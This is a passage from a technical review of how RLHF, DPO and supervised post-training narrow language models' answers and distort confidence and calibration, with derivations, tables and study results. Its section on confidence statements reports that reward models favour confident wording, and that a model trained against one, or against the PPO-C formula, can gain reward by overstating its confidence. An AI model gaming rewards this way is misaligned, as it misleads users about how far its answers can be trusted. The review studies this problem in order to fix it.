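RLHF took its modern form outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Their database stored a share of preference for each clip, so it could have recorded how opinion was divided. But only one person judged each pair, so the shares were always 1 and 0, or a half each for a tie. The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. They fitted one reward function to all the answers, so their method could not distinguish a contractor with unusual taste from one who had misclicked.

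*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Labellers picked the best of four continuations or summaries. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of these choices. They agreed with the labellers on 38% for the sentiment of a story and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers attributed much of this disagreement to the task, since similar outputs often have no clear winner. When they compared finished models, they took the majority vote of three labellers, which also removed the disagreement from the results.

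A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to collect labels with less disagreement. They trained their labellers, gave them regular feedback and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The rate reached 77%, slightly above the 73% at which the researchers agreed with one another. This made the labels more consistent but also moved them towards the researchers' idea of a good summary.

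InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used the same approach for general instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers in a test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. All the comparisons from one ranking reflected one person's opinion, and to save money the team had only one contractor label most of them.

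The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which could reflect very different patterns of disagreement. Two random contractors would agree about 73% of the time if every pair of replies split people 84 to 16, or if people were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. One vote per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated labels would help to find the contested pairs, and that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target for those pairs. They suggested that a minority group's votes might deserve more weight on text that mainly affects that group.

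### How a reward model stores a split vote

To connect each reply's score, r, with people's votes, all these projects used the Bradley-Terry model or an extension of it to several options. It works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each comparison, the training loss is the log score of the model's prediction against the rater's choice. If a share p of people prefer A and the score gap is d, the expected loss is

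$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split between raters gives a reward gap of 0, a 60/40 split a gap of 0.41 and a 90/10 split a gap of 2.20. The reward model therefore preserves the raters' disagreement in the size of the gap. It can learn this from one vote per pair if it trains on many similar pairs and averages over them.

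Real reward models may not average the votes so neatly. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that a single vote sets a target probability of 1, which the model can reach only with an infinite gap between the two replies' scores. A large network can memorise individual votes and push the gaps far beyond what the population's split would justify. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted after a single pass through shuffled comparisons, which they avoided by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. In a separate test, their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose votes they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. These figures don't show whether the gaps were the right size, because accuracy depends only on which reply scored higher.

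### How reinforcement learning sharpens the split

The next step trains the language model, usually called the policy, to write replies that score well. If the score were all that mattered, the best policy would always give the top-scoring reply, even if people preferred it by 51 to 49. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For one prompt, the policy π maximises

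$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

where ρ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over replies, the penalty is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that the reward model has seen, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single output.

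To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

with natural logarithms. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. For two replies, the Bradley-Terry gap then gives

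$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A, and the reference gives both replies the same probability. People favour A by odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would give A 60% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

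| Share of people who prefer A | Policy's share for A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With a neutral reference, β acts as the temperature in the softmax formula, so RLHF with β = 0.1 gives the human split at a temperature of 0.1. In principle, anyone who knew β could work back from 98.3% to 60%, as long as training had reached the optimum and the reference was neutral.

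The 98% is a prediction about where training leads, and real projects differ from the example. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, but they first rescaled the rewards to a variance of 1, so the gaps between rewards were no longer the log odds of a vote. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the average reward to zero, which doesn't change the gaps. Training can also stop before the policy reaches the optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found their policies still well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the distance. How much released models narrow has to be measured, as the next section discusses.

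### When the reference decides

RLHF favours the majority answer only when the reference model doesn't favour another answer too strongly, and the reference is rarely neutral. Suppose it favours B by 80 to 20, while 60% of people prefer A. With β = 1, the policy gives A only 27% of the time. With β = 0.1, the 60-to-40 odds in people's preferences are raised to the tenth power, which outweighs the reference, and the policy gives A 94% of the time. But if the reference favours B by 99 to 1, the policy gives A only 37% of the time even with β = 0.1.

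Such lopsided reference models seem to be common when the outputs are whole replies. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled two replies to each prompt and found that the reference model often gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer replies are usually much less probable.

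Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where the policy practically ignores a minority preference. Either a small β or a lopsided reference model can cause it, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove the reference model's influence. In defence of a β other than 1, they point out that it could correct a reward model whose reward gaps are the wrong size. But a β of 0.1 would help only if the gaps were about ten times too small, and memorising votes makes them too large.

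DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same optimum. It uses the formula for π* in reverse, so that the policy's own probabilities define the reward. Z is the same for both replies and cancels, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where y_w is the reply that the rater preferred and y_l the one they rejected. If 60% of votes go to A, the expression in brackets settles at 0.41. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference, the log odds between the two replies are then 4.1, and the policy again gives A 98% of the time. If the policy memorises a single vote for A instead, nothing in the loss stops the odds from growing without limit.

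### Replacing the penalty with entropy

The table suggests a remedy, which is to set β to 1 and make the reference neutral. Xiao and colleagues do this in a method they call preference-matching RLHF. It drops the reference model and rewards the policy for its own entropy:

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) - \log\pi(y)\big]$$

The earlier derivation still applies, with ρ constant and β equal to 1. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to e to the power of its reward, so the odds between A and B are p/(1 − p), matching the odds among people. The researchers also proved the converse, that this entropy bonus is the only penalty of its type that reproduces people's shares, apart from added terms that don't affect the solution. Its weight must be exactly 1, whereas ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning tunes the weight.

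The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. It then guarantees only that the policy matches the reward model. For the policy to match people, the reward model must also be accurate, and the Bradley-Terry assumption, extended to many replies, must hold. The match is intended only for prompts without a single correct answer.

A policy that matches every pairwise preference share can still misstate how many people hold an opinion when that opinion can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model can recommend tea in three equally good ways and coffee in one, and people prefer each tea reply to the coffee reply by 60 to 40. Each tea reply gets a weight of 1.5 and the coffee reply a weight of 1, so the policy recommends tea 4.5 times out of 5.5, or 82% of the time, rather than 60%. This matters less for a judge that can only answer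 with a rating from 1 to 5, because each opinion then has one wording.

The large number of possible replies also caused problems in the experiments. Most sequences of tokens are nonsense, and an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over them. With OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the plain method produced unreadable text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of over 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. The larger Llama-2-7B did better, but one of its replies was the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus only to replies to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

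They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preference and the reward model's preference on pairs of sampled replies. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. The Llama result used β = 1, as the theory requires, but the OPT result used β = 0.1, which in these experiments meant multiplying the reward model's scores by ten before treating them as the target. This turns a 60/40 preference in the original scores into 98/2, so a closer match to the target could mean a worse match to the original shares. With β = 1, the best improvement for OPT was 24%.

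The remaining error was also large. If the divergence was calculated with natural logarithms, a model would score 1.57 by being certain of a reply to which the reward model gave a 21% chance. Although the method relies on an entropy bonus, its outputs had lower entropy than those of standard RLHF in every setting, and the replies became longer. Llama's average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254 in the setting with the best match for β = 1. The researchers didn't compare the outputs with the votes of several people on the same pair. Their proof explains clearly why standard RLHF doesn't reproduce the shares, but the experiments are weak evidence that this method recovers them from people.

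### Training on the share instead of the winner

Other researchers have kept the penalty and changed the labels. If 60% of raters prefer A, a soft preference label records 0.6, and conservative DPO averages the losses for the two possible votes with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Training then stops pushing the replies apart when the policy's implied preference for A, which is σ of the bracketed expression in the DPO loss, reaches 60%. The implied reward now matches the raters' preferences, but the policy's outputs do not. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither reply, the policy still gives reply A 98% of the time. Soft labels therefore prevent the policy from overshooting the theoretical optimum without changing the optimum itself.

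*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the same soft labels differently. Its method, GDPO, replaces the probabilities of the winning and losing replies with weighted geometric averages of the two. This multiplies the bracketed expression in the DPO loss by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. A unanimous pair counts in full, a 60/40 pair has its gap multiplied by 0.2, and an even split has no effect. Unlike conservative DPO, GDPO doesn't stop training on a 60/40 pair when the model's preference reaches 60%. It learns less from pairs that raters disagree on, but it doesn't aim to reproduce the split.

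GDPO produced better text than ordinary or conservative DPO. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each method on plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film, and compared the results with plans by GPT-4. GDPO's plans won 72% of the comparisons, ordinary DPO's 66% and conservative DPO's 36%. Yet conservative DPO best predicted which of two plans the rater would prefer, averaged over three test sets, so an objective that fits preferences better can produce worse text.

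The paper attributes this to greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. A toy problem with 100 possible actions illustrates the risk. The training data had two peaks, one of them among actions with low rewards. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, and its most probable action had a low reward. DPO and GDPO exaggerated the preference for high rewards, which moved probability away from the low-reward peak. Such a peak is a problem for a system that outputs only its most probable answer, but much less of one for a system that reports the whole distribution.

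The votes came from a larger PaLM 2 model, which also judged the results, so they don't show how real people's votes would have split. Kim and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a loss of the same form as conservative DPO's. They computed each soft label from the difference between two replies' scores, using GPT-4's ratings in one dataset and the net votes of Reddit users in another. On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on a chat benchmark from 6.84 to 6.49 out of 10, while soft labels raised it to 7.23. With GPT-4's ratings, soft labels had a small advantage, scoring 7.53 against 7.40 for ordinary DPO.

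The difference may lie in the labels. Kim and colleagues tuned the formula for converting score differences into probabilities so that the model predicted preferences accurately on held-out pairs. The PaLM study used its rater's probabilities unchanged and deliberately included many pairs with only a modest preference. Neither study had data on the share of people who preferred each option in a pair. Net votes on two Reddit comments show which was more popular, but not what percentage of readers would choose it over the other.

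### Hidden groups of raters

All these methods assume that one score per reply can summarise the raters. That assumption can fail when raters belong to groups that the data don't record. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. If the training data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first, because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%. The fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference, the policy would give B about 95% of the time, although most people's first choice is A.

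Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this is a general property of standard preference learning. When hidden differences affect the votes, it ranks replies by their average rate of winning, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance s², and the probability that a rater prefers A is the chance that a random score for A exceeds a random score for B:

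$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version allows distributions of any shape over a set of score levels. In the example, it could give A a high score with a probability of 60% and a low one with a probability of 40%, with fixed scores for B and C in between. This reproduces all three votes exactly. A's wide distribution would also warn the developer that the reply divides people.

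The method works from ordinary single votes, with no record of who cast them, so it can't identify the groups or tell whether the people who dislike A are the same ones who dislike some other reply. The developer must still decide how to turn each distribution into a reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring replies by the low end of their distribution, using data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. This made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Such a cautious rule protects a minority with strong objections, but it doesn't make the policy's outputs match how people's opinions are divided.

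### Why an assistant might still give the best-liked answer

Many developers would say that none of this is a fault, because a user who asks a question gets one reply, and it should be the one they are most likely to prefer. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the assistant always gives A, 60% get the reply they prefer. If it matches the distribution instead, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time without knowing who is asking, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Stiennon and colleagues moved beyond imitating human summaries partly for a related reason, which is that imitation teaches a model to reproduce the bad ones along with the good.

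This argument is convincing for a single reply to an unknown user. It is weaker when tastes persist, because the same 40% then lose every time. Random variation would also be a poor remedy for them, and asking users what they want or adapting to them would be better. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that could adopt the preferences of particular groups, but warned that someone would still have to decide which groups to represent. The argument also doesn't cover a user who wants ten different ideas.

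The sharpening that helps an assistant is an error in a judge or simulator that has to report how people's opinions divide. A researcher who draws 1,000 simulated respondents from the same policy would get about 983 votes for A instead of 600.

Many judges and simulators are ordinary chatbots with a different prompt, so the same model often has to do both jobs. The derivation describes the probabilities of replies that compete for reward, so it applies most directly to a model's next-token probabilities and sampled answers. It applies less directly to a distribution the model states in words, because "about 60% would prefer A" is itself a single reply. If raters reward accurate estimates, RLHF could make a model more likely to write that sentence while also making it pick the same option almost every time it chooses between A and B itself.

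## How post-training changes confidence and the spread of answers

The theory of RLHF doesn't predict how much the spread of answers narrows in released models, or whether the other stages of post-training contribute. Researchers study both questions by comparing a base model with the versions its developers trained from it. Most use small open models, since companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models.

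In one of the early comparisons, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied 7-billion-parameter Llama models that summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in wording, meaning and logic. RLHF models gave much less varied replies to the same prompt than models with only supervised fine-tuning, and on some measures their replies to different prompts were also more alike. But the RLHF models did better on unfamiliar kinds of input. The penalty weight β for the summarisation models was 0.05, half the value in the earlier example, where a 60/40 preference became 98/2. The researchers used the supervised models as the baseline, so they couldn't measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

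### Drawing from a distribution given in the prompt

A simple test of spread is to give a model a distribution and ask it many times for a single draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran this test in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using five targets, such as a fair coin and a 70/30 choice between A and B. They made 200 calls per target at temperature 1 and computed the total variation distance (TV) between the answers and the target. Even a perfect sampler would have an average TV of about 0.04 by chance.

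| Model | Mean TV, base | Mean TV, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good samplers either. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. But the tuned version was worse than the base version in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the 70/30 target, where tuning cut the error from 0.15 to 0.02.

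The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at every stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could measure how much the error grew at each stage. For OLMo-2, mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added 0.03. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to the base model.

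Further training without instruction tuning did not do the same damage to Qwen2.5-Coder. This model has the same base as the tuned Qwen model and was trained on trillions of extra tokens. Its error was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

They also varied the amount of tuning directly. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights gives the update that tuning made, τ. They then built new models with weights

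$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$$

where α = 0 is the base model, α = 1 is the tuned model and α = 1.25 exaggerates the tuning by a quarter.

| Mean TV at α = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, all of post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

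The error grew with the size of the update, except that OLMo-2's error stayed flat at first. For Qwen, the average probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1.25.

The scaling experiment also gave every model the same prompt. This fixes a weakness in the main comparison, where the base models had three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models had a chat format with none. With the same prompt, the gap between Qwen's base and tuned versions shrank from 0.34 to 0.26, so the prompt format explains some of the original gap but not most of it.

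Larger and newer models have a similar problem. When Jang and colleagues asked five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, each strongly favoured one number. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this comes from post-training without access to the base versions.

### Predicting people's answers

A model that can't follow an instruction to answer A 70% of the time might still reproduce a 70/30 split on a survey question, so tests against human answers matter more for this report. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled the Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In a typical task, the model sees several answers from one person and has to predict that person's next answer. In others, it sees draws from an unknown distribution of numbers and has to predict the next draw. A model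 does well on these tasks if the examples override its first guess.

The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave each tuned model the best of three prompt formats. On tasks that involved predicting a particular person or process, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On eight ordinary benchmarks with the same set-up, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could therefore still use examples in a prompt, but were worse at using them to predict a particular person or process.

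Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. Sorensen and colleagues also compared whole distributions, without any examples in the prompt, on seven datasets that consist mostly of human answers. Instruction tuning increased the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. On opinion questions from surveys in many countries, the divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. It fell only for Llama on an artificial task about drawing from an urn. This is evidence that post-training moves next-token probabilities away from human rating distributions, and it is more direct than the evidence from Jang and colleagues' tests.

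The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled this half to 100% before comparing it with people's answers. Someone who can see only a base model's text, not its probabilities, would have to discard many invalid replies.

Answers can also be spread out because each person is unsure, or because each is certain but disagrees with the others. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) describes two tests to distinguish these cases. One uses data from people who named the colour they associate with each of 199 words, twice per word. People were more consistent with themselves than with one another, which would not be expected if everyone were unsure in the same way. On a measure of this difference, people scored 15.8. None of the 7-billion-parameter models, each playing 150 different people, reached that score.

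The other test asked which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. A clustering method estimated how likely the group was to hold more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and they generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

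In both tests, models with preference training were significantly less diverse than models without it, by about 8 percentage points in the similarity test. Some Gemma models were exceptions. Murthy and colleagues had five pairs of models, but they could not compare the only pair that used human preferences because its base Llama model gave too many invalid answers. The remaining pairs all used AI feedback, so they are evidence about preference training in general more than about RLHF.

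### How Olmo 3 loses its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 with different training data to ask whether the data affect diversity as well as the training method. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 replies and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

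| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Two models wrote all of Think's 2.3 million supervised examples, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but Instruct's supervised stage began from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so part of Instruct's recovery could come from retraining a narrow model on different text. The two versions also ended up at almost the same level of diversity, so broader data may delay the loss more than prevent it.

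Making the Think models answer directly lowered their accuracy on the harder tasks but did not restore diversity, so reasoning before answering was not the cause of the lost diversity.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% of the narrowing remained when the researchers compared only correct solutions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained. Errors are a less convincing explanation on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that includes contested values, where the Think version lost 78% of its variety. These figures measure only how much replies differ from each other, and a base model's replies could vary widely without varying in the way people's opinions do.

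The RL-Zero models gave varied answers but solved only 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think. On creative writing, they did no better than the base model, while a language model judge chose Think and Instruct over the base model more than 97% of the time.

### Why RLHF can't be the only cause

Mistral-7B-v0.3 is the clearest evidence that RLHF is not the only cause. Its tuned version had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, according to its public description, yet its error in Jang and colleagues' test rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much of the increase in OLMo-2 and most of the loss in Olmo 3 Think.

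The supervised objective uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't favour the majority answer. If many people had each written a reply to the same kind of prompt, the best model would reproduce the spread of their replies. The problem is probably the examples, which already have a narrow spread when one or two models have written them, as for Think. Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation.

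Preference training then seems to narrow the answers further, as the theory predicts. In OLMo-2, DPO added as much error as supervised fine-tuning did. In Olmo 3 Instruct, it removed another 23% of the base model's diversity. It had little effect on Olmo 3 Think, which had less diversity left to remove.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has less consistent effects. It made OLMo-2 slightly worse and restored a little variety to Think. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, even without a KL penalty to prevent collapse. One likely reason is that a program that checks answers gives every correct solution the same reward, so training doesn't have to favour any one of them. The RL-Zero models were also much less accurate than Think, so longer training might have reduced their variety further.

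The developer's training method also matters. Llama 3.1 8B changed the least among the models from three families in Jang and colleagues' test, and the Llama model also had the smallest increase in divergence on the Spectrum Suite's survey questions. Neither study can show which part of Meta's training caused these smaller changes.

### Overconfidence about correct answers

Post-training can also worsen correctness calibration. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the chatbots built from them. Averaged over seven multiple-choice tasks, every chatbot had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning and preference training each raised confidence, whether or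 not accuracy improved.

He and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of an answer y to a question x into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

F is the format of the reply, for example starting with a letter from A to D. A base model often doesn't start with a letter, so its probabilities for the four letters are all low. Five worked examples in the prompt get it to use the format, and its probabilities for the letters are then well calibrated. Ideally, post-training would also change only the format, but in practice it changes the letters' relative probabilities too. Worked examples had little effect on the chatbots' calibration.

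### Retraining on questions with known answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the overconfidence is a form of preference collapse, in which a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies does the same with four multiple-choice options, even when its choice is wrong. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is a short extra round of supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The loss is the log score on the correct letter, which is very large when the model is confident and wrong. Training therefore mostly lowers confidence in wrong answers and raises confidence in right ones only slightly.

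| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

These results are for new questions from the same sources as the training data. On a science test from another source, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for Llama and Vicuna and much worse for the other two models. Chat quality stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose models with poor calibration and left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B because it was already reasonably well calibrated.

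More intensive training creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, the Llama model's accuracy reached 83%, but it needed an extra loss term to limit overconfidence. The algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, finds the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the probability of the top answer towards that accuracy. It repeats these steps as the model changes. The resulting ECE was 0.090, less than half the original but well above the 0.024 of the lighter training. Using the extra term alone brought ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the same as guessing.

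### Rewarding honest statements of confidence

Most users never see a model's probabilities, only what it writes about its own confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favour confident wording. They added a high confidence score to one copy of a reply and a low score to another. One widely used reward model rated the confident copy higher 97% of the time when the reply was the better one in a test pair, and 87% when it was the worse one. A language model trained against this reward model can therefore earn more reward by always stating high confidence.

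They tested two corrections to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. PPO-M retrains the reward model R on copies like these. For the chosen reply c and the rejected reply r, with high or low stated confidence, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(c_{\text{high}}) - R(c_{\text{low}})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(r_{\text{low}}) - R(r_{\text{high}})\big)$$

so the reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

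$$\text{reward} = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose r̄ is 0.5. A reply that scores 1 earns 1.4 if the model states a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 if it states 0.1. A reply that scores 0 earns −0.4 if the model states 0.9 and 0.4 if it states 0.1.

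Leng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, with and without written reasoning, for 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO. PPO-C had a lower ECE in all 24 and PPO-M in 23. On GSM8K with written reasoning, Llama's ECE was 0.257 after ordinary PPO, 0.191 after PPO-M and 0.155 after PPO-C. Accuracy rose from 74% with ordinary PPO to 77% with PPO-M and 76% with PPO-C. Scores on two chat benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

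The case against ordinary PPO is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In 13 of the 24 comparisons, the PPO model had a lower ECE than the supervised model it started from, often because accuracy had improved. A lower ECE also doesn't always mean that a model's confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, PPO-C cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, but the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one stayed at 58%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Training had mostly lowered the model's stated confidence overall.

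PPO-C's formula also isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model that is 60% confident doesn't maximize its expected reward by stating 60%. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so whenever the expected score is even slightly above average, the best confidence to state is 1.

### Whether the repairs bring a model closer to people

Neither paper tested whether its repaired models match human rating distributions better. Some improvement is plausible, because tuned models put too much probability on one answer by both standards. A repair that lowers confidence generally could therefore also bring the models closer to human ratings on divisive items.

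But the two goals conflict whenever the majority label counts as the correct answer, because calibration-aware fine-tuning then pushes the model's probability for that label towards 1, however divided people are. Baan and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa also suggests caution, because raising the temperature removed most of the model's ECE but brought its predictions only a little closer to the distribution of annotators' labels.

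The Spectrum Suite results contain a similar mismatch. On people's ratings of political statements, the tuned Llama model had a lower ECE than its base model when predicting individuals' answers (0.055 against 0.084), but a higher divergence from the overall distribution of answers (0.242 against 0.155). This isn't a controlled comparison, because only the prompts in the first test included examples of a person's earlier answers. It does show that a lower ECE on people's answers doesn't guarantee a closer match to their distribution. Running the models on ChaosNLI before and after the repair and measuring their total variation distance from the annotators would test this directly.

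## Supervised training on rating distributions

Retraining a model on questions with known answers can reduce its overconfidence, but such questions contain no information about how people's ratings differ. Developers can train on people's ratings instead. Supervised fine-tuning suits this because its usual loss, cross-entropy, can use a whole distribution as the target as easily as a single answer.

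### Three losses with the same optimum

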